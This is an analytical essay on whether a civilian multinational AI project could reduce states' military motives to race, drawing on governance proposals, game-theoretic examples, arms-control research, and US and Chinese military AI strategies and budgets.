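# Military advantage as a motive for AI racing, and whether a civilian joint project can satisfy it

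## What a civilian joint AI project is, and how the proposals treat military use

A civilian joint AI project is an AI development effort that several states would run together under rules confining it to peaceful uses. No such project exists. Researchers and policy writers have proposed versions of it for some years, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states share near Geneva. Most of the proposals aim to improve safety by replacing many hurried projects with one careful one. Another common hope is that states which build AI together will feel less need to race each other. States race partly for money and partly for military advantage, and a project whose charter has a peaceful-use clause, which bars military use of what it makes, cannot directly satisfy the military motive.

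### Frontier models, weights and computing power

In a joint project, states would pool the work of making frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers at each step to improve its outputs slightly. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are just a very long list, so they are easy to copy, and anyone who has a copy can run and modify the model.

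Training frontier AI takes a great deal of computing power, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The operations run on specialised chips in data centers that are large, expensive and hard to hide. For many steps in making those chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Data and algorithms are harder to control because someone can carry them out of a building on a memory stick. Almost every plan for controlling frontier AI therefore relies on controlling computing power.

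Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a legal limit written in FLOP becomes outdated unless someone keeps revising it.

Frontier models are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's. Belfield thinks this makes CERN a poor comparison, since rival states could work together there because its particle physics had little military value. He calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable" and instead proposes an American-led partnership with allies.

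Even if states set up a peaceful joint project, each would still have reasons to want military advantage. That means being stronger than a rival, so two rivals cannot both have it over each other. The project might end the demand for military advantage, or shrink it until it no longer drives the race. It might leave the demand intact but move it, so that each member funds a separate defense program, a national military AI effort alongside the joint civilian one. Or it might feed the demand through spillover, when knowledge, people, computing power or models from civilian work make military work cheaper or better. Moving and feeding can easily happen together, since a defense ministry with its own program is well placed to use what the civilian project produces.

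### Three proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan, in which only one highly secure facility in the world could lawfully train models above a set amount of computing power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4's training had already used twenty times that amount. Signatory states would make their cloud-computing companies refuse larger training runs and would check each other's enforcement. They would also withhold advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

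Hausenloy and colleagues worry about AI that escapes human control, and they set no rule on military use. The monopoly seems to ban military frontier training, because an army is one more developer outside the facility, but two gaps remain. First, narrow models stay legal everywhere. The paper's examples are medical imaging and fraud detection, but the plan does not distinguish these from a model that picks out tanks in satellite photographs. Second, member states would eventually deploy the consortium's general-purpose systems, once these are safe enough. They discuss how to share the economic gains from that deployment but leave open whether a member's armed forces may use the systems.

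In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had by then left OpenAI, made civilian use part of the definition of a joint AI project. He wanted companies and countries to pool resources "for civilian rather than military purposes". They would start with secure chips and data centers, move on to safety research, and only then work together to push AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would share the results around the world, largely as distilled versions (models trained on the outputs of another model). Frontier work outside the project might be illegal, depending on how far the coalition had got.

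Brundage calls the military question "one of the hardest parts" and says he is unsure about it. He offers two lines of thought. In one, the project stays civilian while states negotiate arms control agreements for AI below the frontier, for instance on lethal autonomous weapons. Some military AI work would continue under ground rules, and the project's own technology could help catch violations. This amounts to accepting separate defense programs and trying to keep them behind the frontier. It does not by itself address a secret military program at the frontier, which Brundage treats as a separate problem for surveillance and espionage.

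Brundage also sketches an alternative that is not limited to civilian work. The project would include defensively oriented military work and perhaps share the results widely, so that nobody could gain an offensive advantage in any region. This depends on being able to distinguish defensive AI from offensive AI, which looks doubtful in cyber operations because a tool that finds vulnerabilities for an owner to fix can also find them for an attacker to exploit. Brundage takes no position on whether the idea makes sense.

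He suggests the collaboration could supply some of its technology to intelligence services to help spot rogue frontier projects, so far as its reputation for neutrality allowed. He also imagines the US National Security Agency regularly testing the collaboration's defenses, though he warns about capture by "the national security state". There are good reasons for both arrangements, but under them even the civilian version would have a working relationship with security agencies from early on.

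The newest proposal is much more specific about voting than about weapons. It comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), a note labelled work in progress and accompanied by a draft treaty. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval, a threshold a thousand times the ceiling in the 2023 consortium plan. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone and to block major decisions, which would need two thirds.

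The draft treaty contains no peaceful-use clause, though a few passages come near one. The project's stated aims include "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology". Countries outside the project that refrain from frontier training and from attacks on members would receive a promise that nobody will use AI to violate national sovereignty, but they would lose it if they fell out of good standing. The constraints on the AI's behavior should also keep it from being loyal to any single country, which would make it poorly suited to a national war plan. None of these passages forbids a member's armed forces from using the project's models for defense or deterrence.

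Under the draft treaty, the test for a training run outside the project is whether the resulting model could meaningfully automate AI research, regardless of any military purpose. These approvals are not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so on a plain reading a simple majority would decide them, and the United States could approve a run for its own defense department. MacAskill does guard against Washington seizing the whole project once it had built AGI. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and the weights would be encrypted in pieces that only two thirds of the founders together could unlock.

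Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is detailed but says little about armies, perhaps partly because it assumes that AGI will serve mainly commercial purposes, not military or scientific ones. Most uses of AGI may be commercial, but states could still fear its military uses, as they do with nuclear physics and rocketry, which are also used mostly for peaceful purposes.

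So only Brundage's plan has an explicit civilian limit, and he is the one who wonders aloud whether to keep it.

### Why pooling might lower military pressure anyway

The argument that a joint project would calm the military race rests on the size of the project's lead more than on any clause about military use. Several developers are now at similar levels, so any that slows down to be careful risks being overtaken. If many states pooled their chips, engineers and trade secrets in one project, outsiders would fall so far behind that cutting corners could not close the gap. For this reason, MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He lists "less competitive pressure to develop dangerous military applications" among the possible gains over a purely American project.

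States also build military AI partly out of fear, because they cannot see what their rivals have and must assume the worst. In a joint project, a state's own engineers would know how capable the most advanced models were and how they behaved. Brundage adds that participants could commit gradually. Company or country A could contribute 1% of its computing power, B could match it, and A could then go to 3%, without either creating a major military risk for itself at any point. As the threat fell, he argues, countries would have less need to invest in costly military AI.

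He also argues that as the joint project grows, an adversary's military AI becomes a smaller fraction of the world's AI capacity. He gives no figures, but some invented ones show what this could mean. Suppose a rival's military controls 10 of the world's 100 units of computing power. The joint project then expands until the world total is 1,000, while the rival's military doubles to 20, so its share drops from 10% to 2%. If the project uses its much larger capacity for the peaceful work of repairing the world's vulnerable software and preparing defenses against engineered diseases, the rival's 20 units may well be able to do less harm than the 10 could before. This seems to be the best version of the argument.

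This argument has limits because the rival's program has still doubled, and defense planners will compare those 20 units with what their own forces have, not with the world total. Civilian capacity counts in that comparison only if the state can turn it to military use in a crisis, in which case the peaceful-use clause has failed. Brundage also concedes that some abilities, such as designing new bioweapons, are dangerous however small the rival's share of the world total.

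The points about the lead and about fear are also slightly in tension. A large lead over a few small or careless developers is reassuring, but a lead over a nuclear-armed rival left out of the project gives that rival a reason to arm. MacAskill himself notes that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone, and Beijing might not see much difference between that and a project in which Washington holds 52% of the votes.

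### Who is inside, and what is banned outside

Two features of the design are therefore decisive. The first is whether the project is exclusive, meaning its members also ban frontier development outside it, or non-exclusive, which leaves national programs free to continue. The second is whether the members are rivals, who fear each other, or allies, who mostly fear someone else.

The Multinational AGI Consortium would be an exclusive project among rivals if the United States and China championed it, as its designers suggest. Its ban covers military frontier training, so a member that obeyed it could no longer seek superiority through a bigger model. That member could still seek superiority through anything below the training limit, including narrow systems, older models, better data, and better ways of fitting AI into weapons and command. It would also have a motive to cheat, because a hidden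 training run would bring a greater advantage when everyone else had stopped. Of the plans here, this one seems most likely to reduce the military race at the frontier, but it also needs the strongest verification.

A non-exclusive project among rivals would require much less of its members than an exclusive one, and would probably achieve less. Each member could still run its own frontier defense program and use the joint work in it. The race would continue as before, except that each side might know somewhat more about the other. Brundage's project would pass through this stage before becoming tighter, and he warns that a member with a secret program could use its vote to slow the collaboration and give its own program time to catch up.

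A joint project among allies would remove little military rivalry, because countries such as Britain and Japan are not building military AI out of fear of each other. The members want an advantage over states outside the project, and an exclusive allied project like Forethought's could strengthen that advantage. In his pitch to Washington, MacAskill openly says the plan would "entrench its dominance in AI". He encourages China to join, though not as a founder. He thinks China would be less likely to join this project than one under the United Nations, and he counts that, along with the racing or conflict it could bring, as a drawback.

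Non-exclusive projects among allies are the most modest kind, and some of their backers do not present them as a way to escape military competition. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a plan for Europe, lists better security against external threats as one benefit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) similarly appeals to the sovereignty of middle powers.

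### Evidence without an example

Governments have not come close to any of these. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Both measures would supervise separate projects rather than create a shared one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two states that matter most, the US and China, are moving further apart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered a single global project, with everyone else still restricted, as one possible condition for relaxing a treaty limit on AI. Finke rated it "Low" on precedent and "Low" on preserving sovereignty, and observed that the project could become powerful relative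 to any one of the states that created it.

There is nothing to observe directly, so the evidence has to come from related areas, each with its own weakness. Theory can show what a state would want under stated assumptions, but not how strongly real governments want it. Strategies and budgets help show that, though governments write strategies partly for show. Contracts and lawsuits are harder to fake because the parties have paid or fought over the terms. Records of theft and diversion help show whether a limit on use can hold at all. Evidence of what happens over decades has to come from space and nuclear energy, where states have shared dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can copy a reactor the way they can copy a file. Statistics across many countries guard against picking a favourite case, but they treat very different agreements as the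 same. Alliances are also relevant because a state that another state has promised to defend may want less military AI of its own, with or without a joint project.

It is hard to tell whether a joint project caused a later change in its members' military AI budgets. If the budgets rose, they might have risen faster without the project. If they fell, the rivalry may already have been fading, and that may have made the project possible. It helps to know whether the project or the change came first, whether the military programs drew their people and machines from the civilian side, and whether members with a dangerous neighbour behaved differently from members without one.

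## Theory: when states in a joint project would still want their own military AI

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. A government cannot be sure what its neighbours intend, so it arms to be safe. Its neighbours, also unsure of its intentions, then arm in response. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the standard account of this problem, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Charles Glaser notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the security dilemma explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still compete and even go to war.

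Jervis modelled the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. He argued that states cooperate more readily when cooperation brings large benefits and mutual hostility does great harm, when cheating gains the cheater little and harms the victim little, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A joint AI project increases the benefits of cooperation and may make members more confident in each other, but it doesn't directly change what a member could gain by arming separately.

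The project also cannot give every member a military advantage over the others. Suppose two rival members' forces rate 5 and 4 on some scale, and the project gives both states a model that adds 3 to each rating. They now rate 8 and 7, so the gap is still 1. If the stronger state wants a gap of 2, or the weaker one wants to catch up, it needs something the other does not have.

Security is different from advantage, because two states can both be safe from invasion. Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the weapons look alike, since a state that only wants safety must then build what looks like an invasion force. It disappears when defending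 is easier and defensive weapons are recognizable. If defending is easier but the weapons look alike, strong defenses still cause some alarm. If attacking is easier but the weapons look different, a peaceful state can at least show its intentions by not buying offensive ones.

A joint project could in principle satisfy a state that arms purely out of fear, by giving every member the same good defenses, but it could not satisfy a state that wants a military advantage over the others.

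### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the logic. Two states each have 100 units of effort to divide between a joint AI project and their own military AI. A unit in the project yields 0.6 to both states, whoever put it in. A unit of military effort yields some amount w to its owner and costs the rival the same w, because military advantage is relative. State A's payoff is therefore:

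0.6 × (A's project effort + B's project effort) + w × (A's military effort − B's military effort)

With w at 0.8, the payoffs to A and B, in that order, are:

| | B puts everything into the project | B puts everything into arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A puts everything into the project** | 120, 120 | −20, 140 |
| **A puts everything into arms** | 140, −20 | 0, 0 |

A gains 20 by choosing arms, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both choose arms and each gets 0 instead of 120. If w is only 0.4, a state that defects alone gets 60 + 40 = 100, which is less than 120, so cooperation holds without inspectors or penalties. The threshold is w = 0.6, because a state loses 0.6 and gains w for each unit it takes out of the project.

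The threshold rises if the project becomes more productive. At 0.9 per unit, cooperation would survive a w of 0.8, which is a point in favor of pooling. Shutting out defectors would also help. In the table, a defector still collects 60 from the other side's work. Without that 60, it would get only 80 and would do better to stay in. But the project would have to identify defectors and keep its results from leaking to them, which is difficult when the results are files.

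Military spillover, by contrast, can destabilize a project that would otherwise be stable. At w = 0.5, a lone defector gets 60 + 50 = 110, so no member has a reason to leave. If the project's output makes military effort 50% more productive, each military unit yields 0.75 and a lone defector gets 60 + 75 = 135, which is enough to make leaving worthwhile. The loyal member's payoff drops from 10 to −15 because its own contributions helped to arm its rival.

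Real states would rarely face such an all-or-nothing choice, because the returns from a joint project diminish. Suppose each of a state's first 50 units of effort in the project yields 1.0 to both states and each of its next 50 yields only 0.2, so full cooperation still gives each state 120. Then for any w between 0.2 and 1.0, including the 0.4 that looked safe above, each state puts half its effort into the project and half into arms. The arms cancel out, so each state gets 100. The joint project succeeds, but each member also runs a separate defense program, which seems a more likely outcome than collapse.

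The example also leaves out repeated play, which helps cooperation. A defector at w = 0.8 gains 20 in the first year, but if its rival then leaves too, it loses 120 in every later year. A patient government would not defect if its rival could detect a defection in time and one year's head start did not decide the contest. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. The example also assumes that the states know w exactly, but real governments have to guess both w and what the other side thinks it is.

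### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Defection is easier to detect with some technologies than with others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe asked why states have managed to limit some weapons but not others. Almost every technology is dual-use, so that label alone explains little, and they used two other measures. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on how the two versions look, how engineers develop them, where states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because the inspector may learn about much else.

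Together the measures give four combinations, with very different prospects for arms control:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | States count from a distance or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": agreements mostly fail (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

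A technology can move between these boxes. In the mid-1960s the United States wanted a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight. American negotiators demanded inspections of both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellite technology became harder to separate from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle.

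Vaynman and Volpe checked the theory against 24 technologies in 29 periods. They rated the support as strong in 23 periods, moderate in one and neutral in five. That is a good record, though they judged the cases for their own theory. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles. The lack of an agreement there is weak evidence, because there is no sign that states seriously tried for one. The detailed histories of missiles and satellites are more persuasive than the count, because the negotiators themselves gave verification as the reason for refusing.

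The theory puts AI firmly in the dead zone, because any sign of military purpose probably lies deep in the software, and both armies and businesses are building AI into nearly everything. Vaynman and Volpe repeat this conclusion in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They reject the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. States could let its inspectors in because a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, whereas inspecting advanced AI might reveal a great deal about both.

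### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this problem into a formal model. One state could secretly arm, and another watches it. If the watcher relies on its own intelligence services, a deal can hold when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. One round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success would raise the cheater's payoff from V, the payoff once the deal has ended, to W. The left side is the deterrent. It depends on S, the extra value the deal creates, which the watcher can pass on as a reward. The cheater loses S if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the watcher detects the attempt, which the watcher does with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future slightly. Better detection raises the left side, so for any given temptation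 there is a minimum level of transparency that makes the deal credible.

If spying cannot provide the minimum useful level of transparency, the state that might arm can let inspectors in. But inspectors also learn where its forces are weak. Beyond some level of transparency, the monitoring state would rather exploit those weaknesses than keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum useful level is below this maximum safe level.

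Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The invented example shows why, if we assume that exposure ends the project and leaves a cheater with 0. At w = 0.8, undetected cheating yields 140, so a one-in-seven chance of exposure is enough to make a state indifferent between cheating and complying. At w = 3, undetected cheating yields 360, and the chance of exposure must reach two in three. A higher w therefore requires closer inspection but does not by itself rule out a deal. However, closer inspection may be unsafe for the state that has to allow it.

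Coe and Vaynman found this problem in different settings. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s largely because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. These cases and the Cold War arms race account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the arming safer inspections would have prevented.

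Their comparison of two nuclear bans is especially useful for AI. A ban on producing bomb material is fairly easy to inspect because the plants are few, large and slow. If states could make the material and had only promised not to turn it into weapons, inspectors would need access to many military bases, because the remaining work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise. Training a frontier model resembles producing bomb material, at least while it takes huge data centers. Adapting a finished model for targeting or cyberattack is much more like turning that material into a weapon. So an exclusive project's ban on outside training runs looks easier to verify than a peaceful-use clause, which restricts what members do at home with models they already have.

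Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, is more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe. He agrees that outside signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. But specialized hardware might confirm some facts about a computation without exposing the rest, and inspectors could try to account for most of a country's chips until little "dark compute" remained. Such methods would ease the trade-off by providing transparency with less exposure, though engineers still have to develop many of them.

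Pooling also helps with part of the problem. Engineers from every member state would work in the project's laboratories and could watch each other there without entering anyone's bases. A purpose-built civilian site would also hold few national secrets. Inspecting defense ministries and contractors' data centers outside the project would be dangerous, and a non-exclusive project would have no obvious right to do it.

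### Keeping military AI recognizable

Vaynman and Volpe think states cannot control AI itself, so in their chapter they propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. The standards might require cryptographic watermarks in military systems, dedicated chips, separate development networks, or decision processes that a human can follow. Members would audit each other and refuse advanced military AI to outsiders who ignored the rules. Companies would join to keep governments as customers and avoid losing access to markets. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

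This plan differs a lot from a civilian joint project because it assumes that states will run separate defense programs. The cartel would leave them free to build military AI and would try to make their programs visible, so that each state could judge the other's strength and perhaps agree on limits later. A state that arms mainly because it cannot see what its rival is doing might still get more reassurance from the cartel than from a peaceful-use clause that nobody can check.

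However, a state that wanted to cheat on the watermark scheme would use an unmarked civilian model. Missiles became easy to recognise because generals wanted them protected in hardened silos, and they would have wanted that without any treaty. Armed forces likewise have their own reasons to keep secret work on separate networks, off the internet. A watermark gives its owner no such benefit, so the scheme depends entirely on audits, which face the same inspection problem.

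Vaynman and Volpe also say that no single state could impose the rules, because AI lacks the choke points of some other technologies. They point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built competitive models despite American export controls. But Belfield counts one to three suppliers at many steps of chipmaking, which suggests that AI does have choke points. The DeepSeek example and Belfield's count are compatible, since a choke point may slow a rival without stopping it.

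They admit that a cartel could form only if cheating brought a short-lived and fairly small advantage. In the worked example, this means w would have to be modest.

### How large is the advantage?

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the military advantage from AGI is smaller than many policy papers assume, at least between nuclear-armed states. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between such states to an auction rather than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

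To escape this situation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly every one launched. A disarming strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, following a plan with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys and choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in or delivered by underwater drone. Fearon thinks even a state without AGI could use these countermeasures.

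His argument does not cover wars against non-nuclear opponents or over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital, and AI could still help a state win those. He mentions that China might try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will generally favor defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground. So w may be low for China and the United States when survival is at stake and considerably higher in a fight over Taiwan. It could also be high for most other states, which have no nuclear weapons and at most an ally's promise to defend them.

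Karl Mueller of RAND focuses on what leaders believe AGI can do, because they will act on those beliefs even if they are wrong. His chapter concerns attacks on a rival's AI program, which might tempt a government that expected to fall fatally behind. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the technology, but he notes that the American government has little influence over how AGI is perceived compared with companies that want to attract investment.

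Brundage warns that if a state believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state has incomplete information. Cold War governments had years to develop the ideas and habits that made deterrence fairly stable, but with AI the strategic balance could change within weeks.

The worst case can affect leaders' budgets even if they think it is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 90% chance that w is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is 5. The average is 0.68, above the threshold of 0.6, so the government puts its effort into arms even though it thinks Fearon is probably right.

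Fearon has the stronger argument on the engineering, but Mueller and Brundage seem more useful for predicting what states will pay for, and one of Fearon's own examples supports them. Russia worried about American missile defense and apparently developed the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly for that reason. Its deterrent survived, as Fearon would predict, but it still spent heavily on new weapons. With AI, too, keeping a deterrent safe will require better cyber defenses and decoys, which are military programs that a civilian project could not run. These programs do not necessarily need the most capable model, though, so the fear of losing a deterrent could lead states to keep developing military AI without always racing at the frontier.

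A joint project might change the beliefs themselves. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions is more dangerous than the abilities themselves, and that governments could use AI to build a shared picture of how a crisis might escalate. She prefers separate national and commercial systems with common protocols, because she considers a single AGI under the United Nations implausible. Mueller lists joint development by American and Chinese firms as a possible way to reassure a rival. He suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. But he warns that sharing technology tends to make a suspicious rival more capable of attack. A project could therefore lower leaders' estimates of w while technology spillover raises its actual value, and theory gives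 little indication of which effect would be larger.

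## Official strategies, budgets and forecasts: what governments want from military AI

Some governments have put in writing what they want from military AI, and the bluntest of these documents comes from Washington.

### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a six-page AI strategy as a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth calls for "Military AI Dominance" and expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". He also writes of an "AI arms race" and of "overmatch", meaning enough superiority to overwhelm an opponent. He names no rival country and does not say how large a lead would be enough, so it is hard to think of an assurance from another state that would satisfy him.

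He launched seven lead projects to set the pace for everyone else:

- *Swarm Forge* pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
- *Ender's Foundry* builds simulations of combat against enemies that also have AI.
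- *Open Arsenal* aims to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years".
- *Project Grant* is supposed to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth does not explain.
- *GenAI.mil* gives leading American models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
- *Enterprise Agents* automates office work.

The last two would look much the same in a tax authority. The other five are about fighting, or about threatening to fight.

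Hegseth's order on supply matters most for a joint project. He told his AI office to arrange with companies to get their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying models. So the American military plans to get its frontier AI from firms that sell to everyone. If an exclusive project with a peaceful-use clause took over frontier development, the military would lose that supply. The department would then have to win an exception, break the rules or use older models, though Hegseth's memo rules out working with models "that are months or years old". A non-exclusive project would cause far less trouble, because the department could keep buying from American companies. Washington therefore has a practical reason to prefer a non-exclusive project, or one without a peaceful-use clause, such as the project in Forethought's draft treaty.

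Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He offers no evidence for this ranking. He applies it to agents for battle management, so it covers more than office assistants that sometimes get things wrong. He also backs it with specific measures. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war", and contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model.

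This passage gives some support to the case for pooling. Hegseth uses the race to justify the extra risk, so if he could verify that a joint project had slowed his rivals, his argument for haste would be much weaker, though his argument for dominance would not.

### What the department asked for and what it may get

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (April 2026) requests $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy, about 7% of the $1.45 trillion total defense request.

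| Budget line | Billions of dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Unmanned systems, defenses against them, and logistics |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centers and other computing power, much of it government-owned |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| Lead projects | 0.5 | Extra money for the strategy's projects |

Most of the drone money would not buy AI. Only $4.5 billion, or 8%, would go to the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. The rest includes $16.9 billion for the machines themselves, $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep. A joint AI project, whether peaceful or not, has little to do with this other spending.

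The $46 billion is more relevant. "Sovereign" here refers to sovereign control, a state's ability to run, modify and use a system without permission from a supplier or another state. The plan includes a "strategic training core", regional computing centers next to military commands, and computers in containers for use near the front. Officials do not say that they would train a frontier model from scratch, but with this equipment they could at least adapt one, and perhaps build one later. An exclusive project would have to check how all these machines were being used, including many beside American headquarters. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that a state will refuse this kind of inspection.

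Congress has not provided the money. All $102.5 billion is in a one-time $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a package of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

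The administration requested far more for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones with American commandos, than the Senate has offered. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to raise the group's funding from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. The Senate's regular defense bill offers an extra $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That is about a twentieth of the request, but thirteen times what the group had in 2026. Senators doubt the funding method more than the aim. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that one-time money cannot sustain long programs, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's package almost a year after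 Congress passed it.

Officials write strategies partly to win budgets, and declaring a race is a good way to ask for more money. What they would give up for military AI is better evidence of how much they want it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if the reconciliation package failed, the department would weigh how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). This suggests that the department wants autonomous weapons and is not just seeking a larger budget. But Michael had not yet cancelled anything, and threatening to cut famous weapons is also a way to pressure members of Congress whose voters build them.

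Even spending that Congress has approved does not show the government's motive, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both buy defenses against drones. The difference matters because a joint project might satisfy only the frightened one. Hegseth's talk of dominance suggests ambition, but he was writing to his own commanders and may have sounded aggressive to make a slow bureaucracy hurry.

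### Chinese doctrine and procurement

Chinese leaders divide the modernization of their armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), into three stages. "Mechanization" brought in modern machinery, "informatization" adds networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI and other emerging technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects the last stage to a theory of victory in which the PLA would try to paralyze an enemy by striking what its forces need to operate together, such as communications, sensors and command posts. AI would help the PLA find these targets and hit them quickly.

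Most of the military text in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March, repeats earlier plans, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. But a passage on "advanced combat forces", which covers unmanned and intelligent warfare, is among the items new to five-year plans under Xi Jinping. The opening chapters warn of growing threats from "hegemony and power politics" and call on China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

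Chinese specialists express the same mixture more openly. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 59 journal articles that Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Their writers saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with the United States militarily or overtake it, and many worried that the PLA was still behind. Together with Hegseth's memo, the articles show something close to a textbook conflict over relative strength, since one side wants to keep its lead and the other wants to close the gap. The articles are several years old, though, and their writers do not decide policy.

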